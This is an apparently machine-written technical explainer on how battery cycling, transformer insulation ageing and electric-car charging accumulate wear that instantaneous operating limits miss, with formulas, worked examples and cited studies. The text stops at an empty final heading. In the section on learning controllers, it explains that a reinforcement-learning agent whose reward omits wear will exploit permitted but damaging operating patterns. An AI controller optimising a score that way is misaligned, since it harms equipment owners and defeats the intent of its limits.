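# Cumulative wear and slow degradation that instantaneous operating limits miss

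## Why a limit at each moment does not limit accumulated damage

Equipment that carries or stores power wears out through use. Heat makes insulation brittle, repeated loading cracks metal, and battery cells lose capacity as they charge and discharge. Engineers call this cumulative damage because each hour of operation adds a little to the total. Once the total is large enough, the component fails or needs replacement. How fast damage accumulates depends on how the equipment runs, which automatic controllers increasingly determine in power systems.

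Most controllers work inside operating limits, such as a maximum temperature, a maximum current or a range of permitted power. These limits protect well against sudden failures like overheating, but less well against slow ones. A controller can keep every reading in range for years and still wear out a component long before its planned retirement, because damage also depends on how long, how often and in what order the permitted states occur. The problem is older than machine learning, and most of the evidence about it comes from conventional automation or simulation. It becomes more pressing when software searches for the most profitable way to run a machine, because the search can settle on patterns of use that nobody considered when setting the limits.

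### When one limit implies the other

An instantaneous limit is a bound that a measured quantity must satisfy at every moment. If x(t) is the state of the equipment at time t and S is the set of permitted states, the limit is

x(t) ∈ S for every t.

A lifetime limit is a bound on damage, cycles or hours added up over the whole service life of a component. Let d(x) be the damage rate, meaning the share of the component's life that one unit of time in state x uses up. Let L be the intended service life and B the damage budget, the total damage that the component may accumulate over that life. The lifetime limit is then

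∫₀ᴸ d(x(t)) dt ≤ B.

Now let d_max be the highest damage rate anywhere in S. A controller that respects the instantaneous limit can do at most d_max × L of damage, so the instantaneous limit guarantees the lifetime limit whenever

d_max × L ≤ B.

If the equipment can stay in its worst permitted state indefinitely, this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. A component planned to last 20 years can use up an average of at most 5% of its life a year. If some permitted state uses up 20% a year, a controller that holds the component there will wear it out in five years without triggering an alarm. Some equipment cannot stay in its worst state indefinitely, as a battery cannot discharge forever. For such equipment, the relevant damage rate is the highest average over any permitted pattern of operation. This is harder to calculate because it requires searching over operating histories and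 not just states.

An engineer could always tighten S until the condition holds, but that would forbid a hot hour or a deep discharge even when one of them would do little harm and earn a lot. Many limits are therefore looser than the condition requires and rely on an assumed duty, the pattern of use that engineers had in mind when they set them. PJM's *outdoor substation conductor ratings*, a guide from the company that runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, states that equipment is not intended to carry more than its normal rating for longer than four hours, though the cumulative time may exceed that while operators restore the system after an event. The guide allows the higher current on the understanding that it will be brief. For transformers, PJM's *power transformers* describes a calculation that starts from a particular load cycle and outdoor temperature. Engineers compute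 the internal temperatures and the loss of insulation life, compare them with limiting criteria, and raise the load step by step to find the largest acceptable peak. The resulting rating applies only to that load cycle, so a controller that ran the same peak twice a day would stay within the rating even though the calculation behind it no longer held.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets*, point out that a Sandia National Laboratories handbook assumed one charge-discharge cycle per day, and that another study assumed new cells every five years. Neither assumption holds when a controller responds to electricity prices. On a day with large price swings, they expect an owner to run about three cycles, and a battery that did this every day would use up its cycles in a third of the time. An earlier proposal capped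 the number of cycles per day. Xu and colleagues object that a cap also blocks extra cycles on days when they are worth the wear, and they prefer to put a price on the damage. Their objection is fair as economics, but pricing the damage does not limit it. If electricity prices swing widely enough for long enough, a controller that weighs revenue against wear will wear the battery out early.

### Three laws of damage

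Checking a lifetime limit requires calculating damage from operating data. Most formulas for doing this build on three old ideas.

For damage that heat drives, the usual starting point is the Arrhenius law of chemical reaction rates:

k(T) = A × exp(−E / (R × T)).

Here k is the ageing rate, T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and A and E (the activation energy) are constants that engineers fit to tests on the material. Total ageing is k added up over time. Because k depends exponentially on temperature, hot hours add far more ageing than cool ones. With an illustrative activation energy of 77 kilojoules per mole, a part that spends half its time at 60 °C and half at 80 °C ages about 30% faster than one that stays at 70 °C. So a limit on average temperature would not be enough either. Transformer engineers use a version of this law fitted to paper insulation. Heat also softens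 the metal of overhead lines, and the standards body IEEE (2013) publishes equations for the resulting loss of strength.

For damage from repeated loading, engineers use Miner's rule. If a component would fail after N₁ cycles of one size, each such cycle uses up 1/N₁ of its life. The rule adds these shares:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + n₃/N₃ + …

where n₁ is the number of cycles of the first size that the component has endured, n₂ the number of the second size, and so on. Failure comes at about D = 1. The rule was made for metal fatigue, but it carries over to batteries, where charging and discharging open cracks in the active material in much the same way. Xu and colleagues cite a small lithium-ion cell that lasts for over 50,000 cycles at 10% depth (each using a tenth of its capacity) and for only 500 at full depth. One shallow cycle therefore costs at most 1/50,000 of the cell's life, and one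 full cycle costs 1/500. Over its life the cell delivers 35 kilowatt-hours if every cycle is shallow and 3.5 if every cycle is deep. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* (2017) gives the same factor of ten. Miner's rule is an approximation, and it can fail outside the conditions in which engineers measured the N values.

The rule needs a list of cycles, and real histories rarely consist of neat ones. Rainflow counting is the standard procedure for extracting them. It begins by reducing the history to its turning points, the levels at which charging gave way to discharging or the reverse. It then takes four turning points in a row, s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and computes the three swings between them:

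Δ₁ = |s₀ − s₁|, Δ₂ = |s₁ − s₂|, Δ₃ = |s₂ − s₃|.

If the middle swing is no larger than either of its neighbours, the procedure counts it as one full cycle of depth Δ₂, deletes s₁ and s₂, joins the ends and repeats the test. Otherwise, it moves one point along. When it finds no more full cycles, it counts each remaining swing as a half cycle.

Suppose a battery falls from 90% charge to 50%, recovers to 60%, falls to 10% and then recharges to 90%. A naive count finds two discharges, of 40% and 50%. Rainflow counting treats the fall from 90% to 10% as part of a single 80% cycle and counts the brief recovery as a separate 10% cycle. If damage grows with the square of depth, the naive count gives 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41, and the rainflow count gives 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. Some battery studies defined a cycle as the stretch between one switch of direction and the next, and Xu and colleagues list this among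 the simplifications that add error.

### The same energy with an eighth of the damage

For example, a battery might have to stay between 10% and 90% of its capacity and charge or discharge at 10% of capacity per hour. It starts at 90%. Over 16 hours it must discharge for eight hours and charge for eight (ignoring energy losses), and the controller can choose the order.

In the deep schedule, the battery discharges for eight hours and then recharges, completing one cycle of 80% depth. In the shallow schedule, it alternates between an hour of discharging and an hour of charging, completing eight cycles of 10% depth. Both schedules move the same energy at the same power, and both stay within every limit. Under the square law, the deep schedule causes 0.8² = 0.64 units of wear and the shallow one causes 8 × 0.1² = 0.08, where one unit is the wear from a full-depth cycle. If the cell lasts for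 500 full-depth cycles and each schedule runs once a day, the deep schedule wears it out in a little over two years and the shallow one in about seventeen. In practice the second figure would be lower, because cells also age even when they are not being cycled.

The square law is a simplification, but a reasonable one. The cell that Xu and colleagues cite fits it almost exactly, since a tenth of the depth gives a hundred times as many cycles. *End-to-End Battery Dispatch with Exact Rainflow Degradation via Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control* (Safarzadeh Ravajiri, Drgoňa and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of home batteries, uses 5.24 × 10⁻⁴ × δ^2.03 for the damage from a cycle of depth δ. With that exponent, the deep schedule does about 8.5 times as much damage as the shallow one.

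Under other formulas, it is less certain which schedule does more damage. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that damage per cycle follows α × exp(β × δ), where α and β depend on the battery's chemistry. Under this formula even a tiny cycle does some damage, and the deep schedule is worse only if β is above roughly 3. Which schedule is gentler therefore depends on the cell, but the operating bounds do not distinguish between the two schedules under either formula.

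### Path dependence

The two schedules contain the same hourly actions in a different order. They illustrate path dependence, which means that damage depends on the history of operation as well as the present state. A fixed penalty per unit of discharged energy adds up to the same total for both schedules, so it cannot steer the controller toward the one that causes less wear. Safarzadeh Ravajiri and colleagues include such a penalty as a naive baseline for this reason.

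Even a fee that varies with the state of charge (the energy stored, as a share of capacity) cannot match the damage each step does. Suppose the battery is at 50% and is about to discharge to 40%. If it has just charged up from 40%, the step completes a 10% cycle and adds 0.01 of damage. If it has come straight down from 90%, the step deepens a discharge from 40% to 50% and adds 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The state and action are the same in both cases, but the second step does nine times the damage. Srinivasa and colleagues conclude from simulated battery fleets that a policy that picks the least damaging action at each step can do badly over time, because an action that looks harmless now may turn out to be part of a deep cycle later.

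Damage can be priced step by step if the fee depends on some memory of the past as well as present readings. Xu and colleagues show one way to do this. They model the battery as a series of segments, make each deeper segment more expensive to discharge, and track the energy in each segment, which provides the memory. With ten segments and the square law, the costs run 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on. An 80% discharge passes through eight segments and costs 0.64 in total, while a battery that alternates between small discharges and small charges keeps reusing the cheapest segment at 0.01 each time. Xu and colleagues report that the error against a full rainflow count approaches zero as the number of segments grows.

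Srinivasa and colleagues use a reward that depends at each step on only the most recent turning point of each battery's charge. This reward approximates the true damage, and they run the full rainflow count afterwards to check the approximation. *Optimal Battery Control Under Cycle Aging Mechanisms in Pay for Performance Settings* gives a simpler rule for a battery that follows a grid operator's signal. The controller follows the signal until the charge reaches a threshold computed from the market price and the ageing model. The rule's performance stays within a constant gap of the best possible with perfect foresight, however long the battery operates. A limit on the present state can therefore control wear quite well if it is derived from a model of damage.

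### Wear and reserves

Like damage, stored energy builds up over time, and a limit on power does not constrain the total. Xu and colleagues describe a battery rated at 36 megawatts with 3 megawatt-hours in store. It can discharge at full power for five minutes before it is empty. American reliability rules require a battery that sells reserve capacity (power held ready for emergencies) to store enough energy to sustain its commitments for an hour. If this battery promises 1 megawatt of reserve, it may therefore schedule only 2 megawatts of ordinary output, a restriction that cannot be worked out from its 36-megawatt power limit alone.

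Unlike wear, a depleted reserve can recover. A battery that has run low can be recharged in hours, whereas a cracked electrode stays cracked until somebody replaces the cell. Operators can also measure stored energy fairly directly and set a minimum for it, which works like any other instantaneous limit. A similar limit on wear requires accumulated damage D to stay within a budget B at every moment, but it does nothing until the budget is almost gone, when the only remedies are to stop using the component or replace it. A useful limit on wear therefore has to restrict the rate of damage long before that point.

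### Where learning controllers are in use

A conventional controller follows a rule written by an engineer, while a learning controller gets its rule for choosing actions from data or from trial and error. The most common trial-and-error method is reinforcement learning. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes it as learning from experience how to make a sequence of decisions, with a reward as the feedback. Training usually takes place in a simulator. The program tries actions, more or less at random at first, a scoring function grades the results, and the program's rule shifts towards actions that score well. If the score leaves out wear, training gives the program no tendency to avoid it. Only the operating limits then restrict damaging patterns of use, and the battery example shows how much wear those limits can allow.

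As of 2026, learning controllers do not appear to run large transmission grids. Human operators run them from control centres and must keep lines within thermal limits, hold voltage in a safe range and balance supply with demand. The learning agents that van der Sar and colleagues survey act on simulated grids and come mostly from a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019. In the control room, software gives advice. The Texas grid operator ERCOT, in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), presents machine learning as decision support that offers operators recommendations. In California, a set of AI agents reviews more than 500 requests for equipment outages each night. Khuhro (2026), in the vendor's account of that system, *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, states that human reviewers keep the final authority. These agents analyse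 documents and grid data and, unlike a learning controller, do not set the output of any machine.

Patterson-UTI, an oil and gas drilling company, trained a reinforcement learning agent on data from more than 100 rigs to recommend when crews should start and stop generators. Whitfield (2026) reports in *Novel machine learning agent adds predictive capability to automated generator controls* that field trials had fewer shutdowns than under the older rule-based system, with about the same number of generators running, and that crews dismissed the agent's advice less often. Fewer shutdowns probably mean less wear from starting and stopping, but the reported results do not include a measurement of wear.

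Some AI agents also control equipment directly. NS Energy's *AI Brings Smarter Control to Fusion* describes an agent that trained in a digital replica of a fusion device and then sent commands to magnet coils at DIII-D, a research machine in San Diego. The clearest industrial case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several reinforcement-learning agents directly control acid gas removal, according to Yokogawa (2025), the company that built the system. Its engineers trained the agents in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. Yokogawa reports that the plant uses 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less electricity, and that it runs more steadily with less manual intervention. These are the supplier's own early results, and none of them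 measures wear on pumps, valves or other equipment.

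## Transformer insulation that ages below its temperature limit

A transformer raises or lowers voltage by passing power between coils of wire called windings. In most large units, the wire is wrapped in paper and the windings sit in a tank of oil, which insulates them and carries heat away. The paper is mostly cellulose, and heat makes it brittle even at temperatures that the operating limits allow. Engineers have published formulas for this ageing for decades, so operators can calculate how much of the insulation's life a day of permitted operation uses up. The evidence comes from loading guides, laboratory tests and thermal models. Some of the newer models are neural networks, but none of the evidence involves a learning controller.

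The two dominant guides are IEC 60076-7, *Loading guide for mineral-oil-immersed power transformers* (International Electrotechnical Commission [IEC], 2018), and C57.91. IEEE (2026) published a new edition of C57.91 in March, replacing the 2011 edition.

### From load to hot spot

Current heats the windings, and the heat passes into the oil, which rises to the top of the tank. Operators can measure the temperature there with an ordinary thermometer. Some part of the winding is always hotter than the oil, and the paper ages fastest at that point. The hot-spot temperature, the highest temperature in the winding insulation, is therefore the figure that matters for ageing. Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Physics Informed Neural Networks for Reliable Transformer Prognostics*, set out the usual way of estimating it, which is to add a calculated difference to the top-oil temperature:

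θ_h = θ_o + Δθ_h.

The top-oil temperature θ_o follows from the load and the weather. The IEC equation for it, as given in *Data-Driven vs Traditional Approaches to Power Transformer's Top-Oil Temperature Estimation* (2025), is

[(1 + K² × R) / (1 + R)]^x × Δθ_or = k₁₁ × τ_o × dθ_o/dt + (θ_o − θ_a).

The left side is the temperature rise the oil would eventually reach under a constant load. K is the load as a share of rated load, R is the ratio of load-dependent losses to constant losses, Δθ_or is the oil's rise at rated load, and x is an exponent that engineers fit to tests. On the right, θ_a is the air temperature, and the time constant τ_o and the factor k₁₁ determine how slowly the oil approaches that rise. The hot-spot difference Δθ_h settles at its rated value multiplied by K^y, where y is another fitted exponent.

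*Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) gives the parameters of a real transformer rated at 1,100 kilovolt-amperes. Its load losses are 11.6 times its constant losses, and at rated load its hot spot is 15.1 °C above the top oil. If the top oil is 55 °C warmer than 20 °C air at rated load, the oil exponent x is 0.8, and the winding exponent y is 1.3, the hot spot settles at about 90 °C at rated load and about 111 °C at a load 20% higher.

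The oil in this transformer heats slowly, with a time constant of 267 minutes, so a two-hour overload produces only about 36% of the eventual rise in oil temperature (taking k₁₁ as 1). A transformer can therefore carry a short peak that would be harmful if it lasted all day. The winding responds much faster, with a time constant of about ten minutes. According to the IEC equations, a jump from no load to full load pushes this transformer's hot spot about 26 °C above the top oil within an hour, before the difference falls back to 15 °C. If the oil is already warm from earlier load, a controller that relies only on the oil thermometer will miss most of this jump.

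### How paper wears out

The cellulose in insulating paper consists of long chains of sugar units. Engineers describe the paper's condition by its degree of polymerization, the average number of units in a chain. *Predecting power transformer health index and life expectation based on digital twins* gives a value above 1,200 for a new transformer and 250 for one near the end of its life. Heat breaks the chains directly, and oxygen and water also break them down.

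Paper with short chains can still insulate well, but it has lost most of its mechanical strength. A fault elsewhere on the grid can drive a very large current through the transformer, creating strong mechanical forces between the windings. The weakened paper may fail under those forces, even though every reading was in range during normal operation.

The damage is also hard to undo. Operators can clean or replace old oil, but according to *Monitoring of Low Levels of Furfural in Power Transformer Oil*, degraded paper has to go back to the manufacturer and may require entirely new windings.

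### Why the two guides use different reference temperatures

For ordinary kraft paper, the IEC guide gives the relative ageing rate as

V = 2^((θ_h − 98) / 6).

The rate is 1 at 98 °C and doubles with every 6 °C. The IEEE guide uses an Arrhenius law for thermally upgraded paper, which manufacturers treat chemically so that it breaks down more slowly:

F = exp(15,000/383 − 15,000/(θ_h + 273)).

Here 383 is 110 °C in kelvins, so the rate is 1 at 110 °C. The constant 15,000 corresponds to an activation energy of about 125 kilojoules per mole. The IEC guide uses the same constant in its definition of upgraded paper. Near 110 °C, the rate doubles about every 7 °C.

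| Hot-spot temperature | IEC rate, ordinary paper | IEEE rate, upgraded paper |
|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 98 °C | 1 | 0.28 |
| 110 °C | 4 | 1 |
| 120 °C | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| 140 °C | 128 | 17 |

Each column is relative to a different normal life, so the two columns do not directly show how much longer upgraded paper lasts. The IEC guide's assumed normal life is 30 years at 98 °C, according to Ramirez and colleagues. The IEEE guide's is 180,000 hours, or about 20.5 years, at 110 °C, according to the instrument supplier Weschler.

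Most of the 12-degree gap between the reference points comes from the insulating paper. Oommen and Prevost (2005), in *Transformer Insulation Upgrading and the Loading Guide Equations*, note that manufacturers have upgraded this paper since the 1960s and that the upgraded kind is used mostly in North America. According to a table by the insulation maker Weidmann, American engineers arrived at 110 °C by adding 30 °C for the air, 65 °C for the average rise of the winding and 15 °C for the hot spot. For older transformers with ordinary paper, the same sum was 30 + 55 + 10 = 95 °C, close to the IEC figure. An operator who applied the IEEE formula to a transformer with ordinary paper would badly underestimate its ageing.

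Both guides also have temperature limits. The IEC guide distinguishes normal cyclic loading from prolonged emergencies and from emergencies shorter than 30 minutes. The usual hot-spot limit for normal cyclic loading is 120 °C, and engineers accept 140 °C or more in an emergency.

### Two days under the same limit

Take a transformer with ordinary paper and a limit of 120 °C. On the first day, its hot spot is at 80 °C for 20 hours and at 110 °C for four. The IEC formula gives

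20 × 0.125 + 4 × 4 = 2.5 + 16 = 18.5 hours of normal life.

On the second day, the hot spot stays at 110 °C throughout:

24 × 4 = 96 hours of normal life.

Both days peak at the same temperature, more than 10 °C below the limit. Insulation with a nominal life of 30 years would last 39 years if every day were like the first, but only seven and a half if every day were like the second.

On the first day, the four hot hours cause 86% of the ageing. A transformer held at that day's average of 85 °C would use up only 5.3 hours of life. With upgraded paper and the IEEE formula, the two days use up 4.7 and 24 hours, so the contrast between them is about the same.

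At a constant 120 °C, ordinary paper would use up its 30 years of life in less than two and a half years. A temperature limit alone would have to be 98 °C to guarantee the full 30 years. That limit would rule out the first day's operation, even though the first day ages the paper less than a normal day does.

The IEC guide defines normal cyclic loading by accumulated ageing. A transformer may run hotter than its reference conditions for part of a cycle, which usually lasts a day, as long as cooler hours offset the extra ageing. Planners can apply the same principle over longer periods, so that cool weeks offset hot ones. The limit is therefore a damage budget of one day's normal ageing per day. But IEC guides are recommendations, and a controller will keep to the budget only if someone programs it to add up the ageing.

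### Dynamic rating and the margin it uses

A fixed rating has to be safe on a hot day, so it leaves capacity unused on a cold one. Dynamic rating lets operators load equipment according to the weather and the equipment's thermal state. The simplest version adjusts the rating for air temperature alone. *Benefits of Dynamic Thermal Rating for Distribution Transformers Under Accelerated Load Growth* (2026) describes a rule that cuts the rating by 1.5% for each degree above 30 °C and raises it by 1% for each degree below. Under this rule, a transformer may carry 85% of its nominal load at 40 °C and about 130% at 0 °C. More detailed methods calculate the thermal state from weather data and the transformer's parameters, which frees up more capacity but leaves a smaller safety margin.

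The 1,100 kilovolt-ampere transformer shows why the rule works. Under the same assumptions, 30% more load adds about 33 °C at the hot spot, which roughly cancels a 30-degree drop in air temperature. The paper then ages at about the rate its designers expected, so its life expectancy is about the same as at rated load in standard weather.

If the operator had kept to the fixed rating, however, the hot spot would have been 30 °C cooler on the freezing day, and by the IEC formula the paper would have aged at a thirty-second of the rate. Each hour in the cold would have used about two minutes of the paper's life instead of an hour. The transformer still gets its nominal life, but it loses the extra years that cold weather and light loads would have given it. Overnight car charging can have a similar effect, because it loads the transformer during hours when it would otherwise cool down.

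There is a good economic case for accepting this ageing. The IEEE Power & Energy Society's page *IEEE C57.91 Guide for Loading Mineral-Oil-Immersed Transformers and Step-Voltage Regulators* describes ageing fleets, long waits for new equipment and growing demand. Custom ratings based on a transformer's actual design can release unused capacity and delay expansion projects. Unused insulation life is also worth little if the owner scraps the transformer for other reasons.

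A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive is. If a transformer costs $1 million and has a nominal life of 30 years, an hour of normal ageing is worth about $3.80 and an hour at 120 °C about $48. Delaying a $1 million expansion by a year at 5% interest saves $50,000, which would cover about 1,000 hours at 120 °C, or nearly a year and a half of the transformer's life. On these figures, the owner would roughly break even. But this assumes that the owner can buy a replacement when the old unit wears out, which long delivery times make less certain. It also leaves out the cost of an outage if the worn transformer fails first.

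### Water, oxygen and distorted currents

The formula for ordinary paper has temperature as its only input, but paper at the same temperature can age at very different rates. The 2018 edition of the IEC guide describes ageing as a combination of pyrolysis (breakdown by heat), oxidation and hydrolysis (breakdown by water), and it includes separate ageing rates for different levels of oxygen and moisture. *A Modified Aging Kinetics Model for Aging Condition Prediction* reports a laboratory test of the effect of water on pressboard, a thick board also used as transformer insulation. The experimenters prepared samples with initial moisture between 0.78% and 3.82% and aged them at 150 °C. The wetter the board was at the start, the faster its degree of polymerization fell. The direction of the effect is clear, but the measured rates do not apply directly to normal operation, which is far cooler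 than 150 °C.

Ageing paper also produces water and acids. *Development of New Accelerated Aging Test* explains that the additives in upgraded paper work partly by consuming water and neutralising acid. Without these additives, the water and acids can speed up further ageing, so a worn transformer may lose more life in a hot hour than a new one would. The simple formula misses this path dependence because it gives the same total for the same temperatures in any order. Wet insulation can also release gas bubbles when it gets very hot, which is a separate way for a transformer to fail.

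Electronic loads such as computers, chargers and variable-speed motors draw a distorted current that contains harmonics, which are components at multiples of the grid frequency. Harmonics cause extra eddy currents (small circulating currents that heat the metal), and this heating grows with the square of the frequency. If a current includes a fifth harmonic at 20% of the size of the main component, the eddy losses in the winding double. The total current is only 2% higher, which has little effect on whether the load exceeds a current limit. But if eddy losses normally make up a tenth of the winding's heat, the heat increases by about 14%.

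Dhakal, Chamana and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Review of Grid Integration Challenges and Flexibility Opportunities*, connect this mechanism to data centres, whose power supplies are almost entirely electronic. The usual remedy is derating, which means limiting the transformer's load to less than its nameplate rating. Part of the review's evidence comes from studies of other electronic loads rather than measurements at data centres. The same physics should apply, but how much faster a given transformer ages will depend on the equipment it supplies.

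### Estimating wear inside a sealed tank

Operators can't inspect the paper in a working transformer, so they have to infer its condition. One way is to estimate the paper's temperature and add up the ageing over time, but small errors in temperature cause large errors in estimated life. By the IEC formula, an error of 3 °C changes the estimated ageing rate by about 40%, and an error of 6 °C doubles or halves it.

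The choice of exponents alone can cause errors of this size. The redline version of the IEC guide, which shows wording from earlier editions, compares two sets for one type of cooling. The guide used an oil exponent of 0.8 and a winding exponent of 1.3, while the standard for factory tests used 0.9 and 1.6. For the example 1,100 kilovolt-ampere transformer at 20% overload, the second pair raises the calculated hot-spot temperature by about 3.6 °C and the ageing rate by about 50%.

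Fibre-optic sensors inside the winding can replace part of this calculation with a measurement. They have greatly improved thermal models, especially for sudden load changes, according to the same redline version. According to the 2018 edition, they have become standard practice, although the number per transformer varies widely. Ramirez and colleagues nevertheless call direct measurement difficult and expensive, and say that engineers generally estimate the hot spot from the top-oil temperature. Even with sensors, nobody can be sure that one of them is at the hottest point.

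Ramirez and colleagues try to quantify the uncertainty. They train a neural network to predict how oil temperature varies with height in the tank, fitting it to both known temperatures and the equation for heat flow. The network is Bayesian, so it produces a range of likely temperatures rather than a single value. They pass this range through a formula for winding temperature and then through the IEC ageing formula. In their tests, the method was more accurate than a simpler one that estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network.

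A range is useful because the ageing formula rises so steeply with temperature. If the hot-spot estimate has a standard deviation of 6 °C and the errors follow a bell curve, the expected ageing is about 27% higher than the ageing at the average temperature. An operator who used only the best temperature estimate would therefore tend to underestimate ageing. A follow-up study, *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, separates random variation from uncertainty that more data could reduce, which would help an operator decide whether to buy another sensor.

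Ramirez and colleagues compared their estimates with a detailed numerical model, which they had developed and tested with measurements from a solar power plant. This comparison checks the temperature estimates, but not how much strength the insulating paper has lost. Even a very precise temperature estimate can lead to a wrong estimate of the paper's life if the paper is wetter than the ageing formula assumes.

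Chemical and electrical tests give more direct evidence of the paper's condition. As cellulose breaks down, it releases furfural and related compounds into the oil, where a laboratory or a sensor can detect them. *Accurate Assessment of Moisture Content and Degree of Polymerization in Power Transformers* (Kunakorn, Pramualsingha and colleagues, 2023) estimates both properties from the insulation's response to an applied voltage. Tests like these can reveal that a temperature-based estimate has drifted. But they reflect the insulation as a whole, so a small area of badly worn paper at the hot spot may hardly affect the result. They also detect damage only after it has happened, so a controller choosing the next hour's load still needs the temperature model.

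### Transformers that outlive their nominal life

Concern about this ageing may be overstated, because experience has shown the predicted lifetimes to be too short. Oommen and Prevost write that engineers had recognised that power transformers lasted much longer than the guides predicted, and that this was part of the reason for revising the IEEE guide in 1995. The older guide counted paper as worn out once it lost half its tensile strength. For upgraded paper, the IEC guide puts that point at 65,000 hours at 110 °C, or about seven and a half years. The 1995 revision set normal life at 180,000 hours, nearly three times as long, for the same paper.

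Nominal life is partly a convention. The IEC guide describes normal life expectancy as a "conventional reference basis". According to minutes from an IEEE subcommittee on insulation life, the end of life is hard to define precisely because it depends on the electrical and mechanical demands on the material. A transformer with weak paper may run for many more years if it has no severe fault.

Light use explains much of the rest. If a hot spot stays at 80 °C, the IEC formula gives ordinary paper a life of 240 years. Other problems, such as leaking seals or a lack of spare parts, would end the transformer's service long before that. CIRED's *Lifetime Extension Options for Electrical Equipment* (2023), a report by a working group on electricity distribution, adds that owners commonly replace equipment before it stops working to avoid outages. The age at which owners retire transformers is therefore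 poor evidence of how long the insulation would last under heavier use.

The objection weakens any claim that a particular transformer will fail after 30 years. It does much less to weaken the comparison between the two days, because the second day uses up about five times as much life as the first whether the total is 20 years or 60. The objection also relies on transformers that mostly ran well below their ratings, and dynamic rating and new electrical demand are changing that. Even under past conditions, not every transformer lasted, and *Monitoring of Low Levels of Furfural in Power Transformer Oil* notes that insulation sometimes begins to degrade much earlier than the expected 30 years.

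## Electric car charging and the ageing of many local transformers

The last transformer before a customer's meter is usually small, and in North America it often supplies fewer than a dozen homes. Its paper insulation ages by the same chemistry as in a large transformer, but there are far more small transformers and utilities monitor them less closely. *Minimizing the impact of EV charging on the electricity distribution network* (2015) estimates that the European Union has about 5 million of them and attributes about 70% of transformer failures to ageing.

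Electric cars add a large new load to local transformers, and software increasingly controls when charging starts. The evidence on load comes from a field experiment and a field trial, while the estimates of ageing and failure come from simulations. Only the simulations include learning controllers.

### Many chargers on one transformer

A typical home charger draws about 7 kilowatts. Its current limit protects the charger and its wiring, but the transformer carries the combined load of all the chargers and everything else in the homes. Planners have been able to install fairly small transformers because households rarely peak together. They measure this with the diversity factor, which is the sum of the individual peaks divided by the peak of the combined load. *Smooth Operator?* (Rapson and Shaffer, 2025) gives the example of 24 households with peaks of 2 kilowatts each. If every household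 peaks in a different hour, the combined peak is 2 kilowatts and the factor is 24. If they all peak together, the combined peak is 48 kilowatts and the factor is 1.

Differences in when cars charge do not reliably average out in small groups. In charging data from real cars, Rapson and Shaffer found that the average load of 100 cars followed a similar pattern each day, while groups of ten varied widely. A utility could cap every charger at an equal share of the transformer's spare capacity, but then a car would charge slowly even when its neighbours were away.

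Reddy (2026), in *Deadline-Aware Electric Vehicles Charging with Distribution Transformer Overload Mitigation*, simulates a controller that divides a transformer's capacity among cars according to need. The transformer is rated at 100 kilowatts and has an operating limit of 120. Cars arrive in the afternoon and evening, need 8 to 30 kilowatt-hours each, and can draw up to 7 kilowatts. In the busiest scenarios, 35 cars could together draw 245 kilowatts without any charger exceeding its own limit, and some of them must leave undercharged.

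The controller minimises the sum of an ageing term and a penalty for undercharging:

Σ (P_t / P_rated)^α + Σ π_j × δ_j / E_j.

P_t is the transformer's total load in each 15-minute step, and the exponent α is 2 in the main runs. E_j is the energy that car j needs, δ_j is the part it has not received when it leaves, and π_j is larger for drivers with less flexibility. The load must also stay below 120 kilowatts.

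Reddy compares three ways of scheduling the cars. Two are offline schedules with perfect knowledge of the day, one with the ageing term and one without it. The third is an online rule that uses only present information. It ranks the cars by an urgency index,

U_j = π_j / (E_j × time left × g),

where g is the extra ageing from one more kilowatt of load. The rule gives the most urgent car as much power as it can take, then moves down the list until it reaches the transformer's limit or a car with an index below 1.

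The four scenarios have 8, 20, 35 and 35 cars, and some of the cars in the last scenario are critical. Reddy averages each scenario over 30 simulated days using an invented household load profile, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. Including the ageing term reduced ageing in all four scenarios. The online rule aged the transformer more than the offline schedule did, but it left less charging undone. A higher α reduced ageing but left more cars short of energy, especially in the scenarios with 35 cars.

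The ageing term rises much more slowly with load than the formulas that transformer engineers use. With α at 2, a load 20% above the rating counts as 1.44 times the ageing at rated load. In the 1,100 kilovolt-ampere transformer from the previous section, the same overload eventually raises the hot spot from about 90 °C to 111 °C, and by the IEC formula the paper insulation then ages nearly twelve times as fast. To match that, α would have to be about 13. The term also doesn't depend on earlier load, so a quarter of an hour at 120 kilowatts counts the same whether the oil is cool or has been heating up all evening. This objective therefore puts too small a penalty on operating at the top of the controller's permitted range.

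### Savings below the rated load

Coordinating when cars charge and heat pumps run can also slow ageing in a transformer that never exceeds its rating. *A Thermal-Electrical Co-Optimization Framework for Active Distribution Grids* (Panagi, Spanias and Aristidou, 2026) simulates a winter day on a low-voltage network in Cyprus. A 315 kilovolt-ampere transformer supplies about 90 homes and businesses, half with electric cars and half with heat pumps. When cars charge on arrival, their load coincides with evening heating and takes the transformer above 80% of its rating. The coordinated schedule spreads out the charging and runs the heat pumps more at midday, when solar output is high. This reduces average ageing over the day by 41%, as calculated with the IEEE formula.

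The schedule minimises electrical losses and wasted solar power, so the slower ageing is a side effect. Part of the slowdown comes from the controlled devices using 31% less energy on the day studied. The cars took 163 kilowatt-hours instead of 259, with the rest of their charging left for other days, and the heat pumps used 866 instead of 1,227, with a slightly lower average indoor temperature.

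A 41% reduction saves more insulation life the hotter the transformer was beforehand. At a constant hot spot of 80 °C, upgraded paper uses up about 52 minutes of normal life a day, so the reduction would save 21 minutes a day. At 110 °C it would save almost ten hours a day. Coordinating charging below the rated load is therefore most valuable on hot days and for transformers that cool poorly.

### Off-peak prices that start cars together

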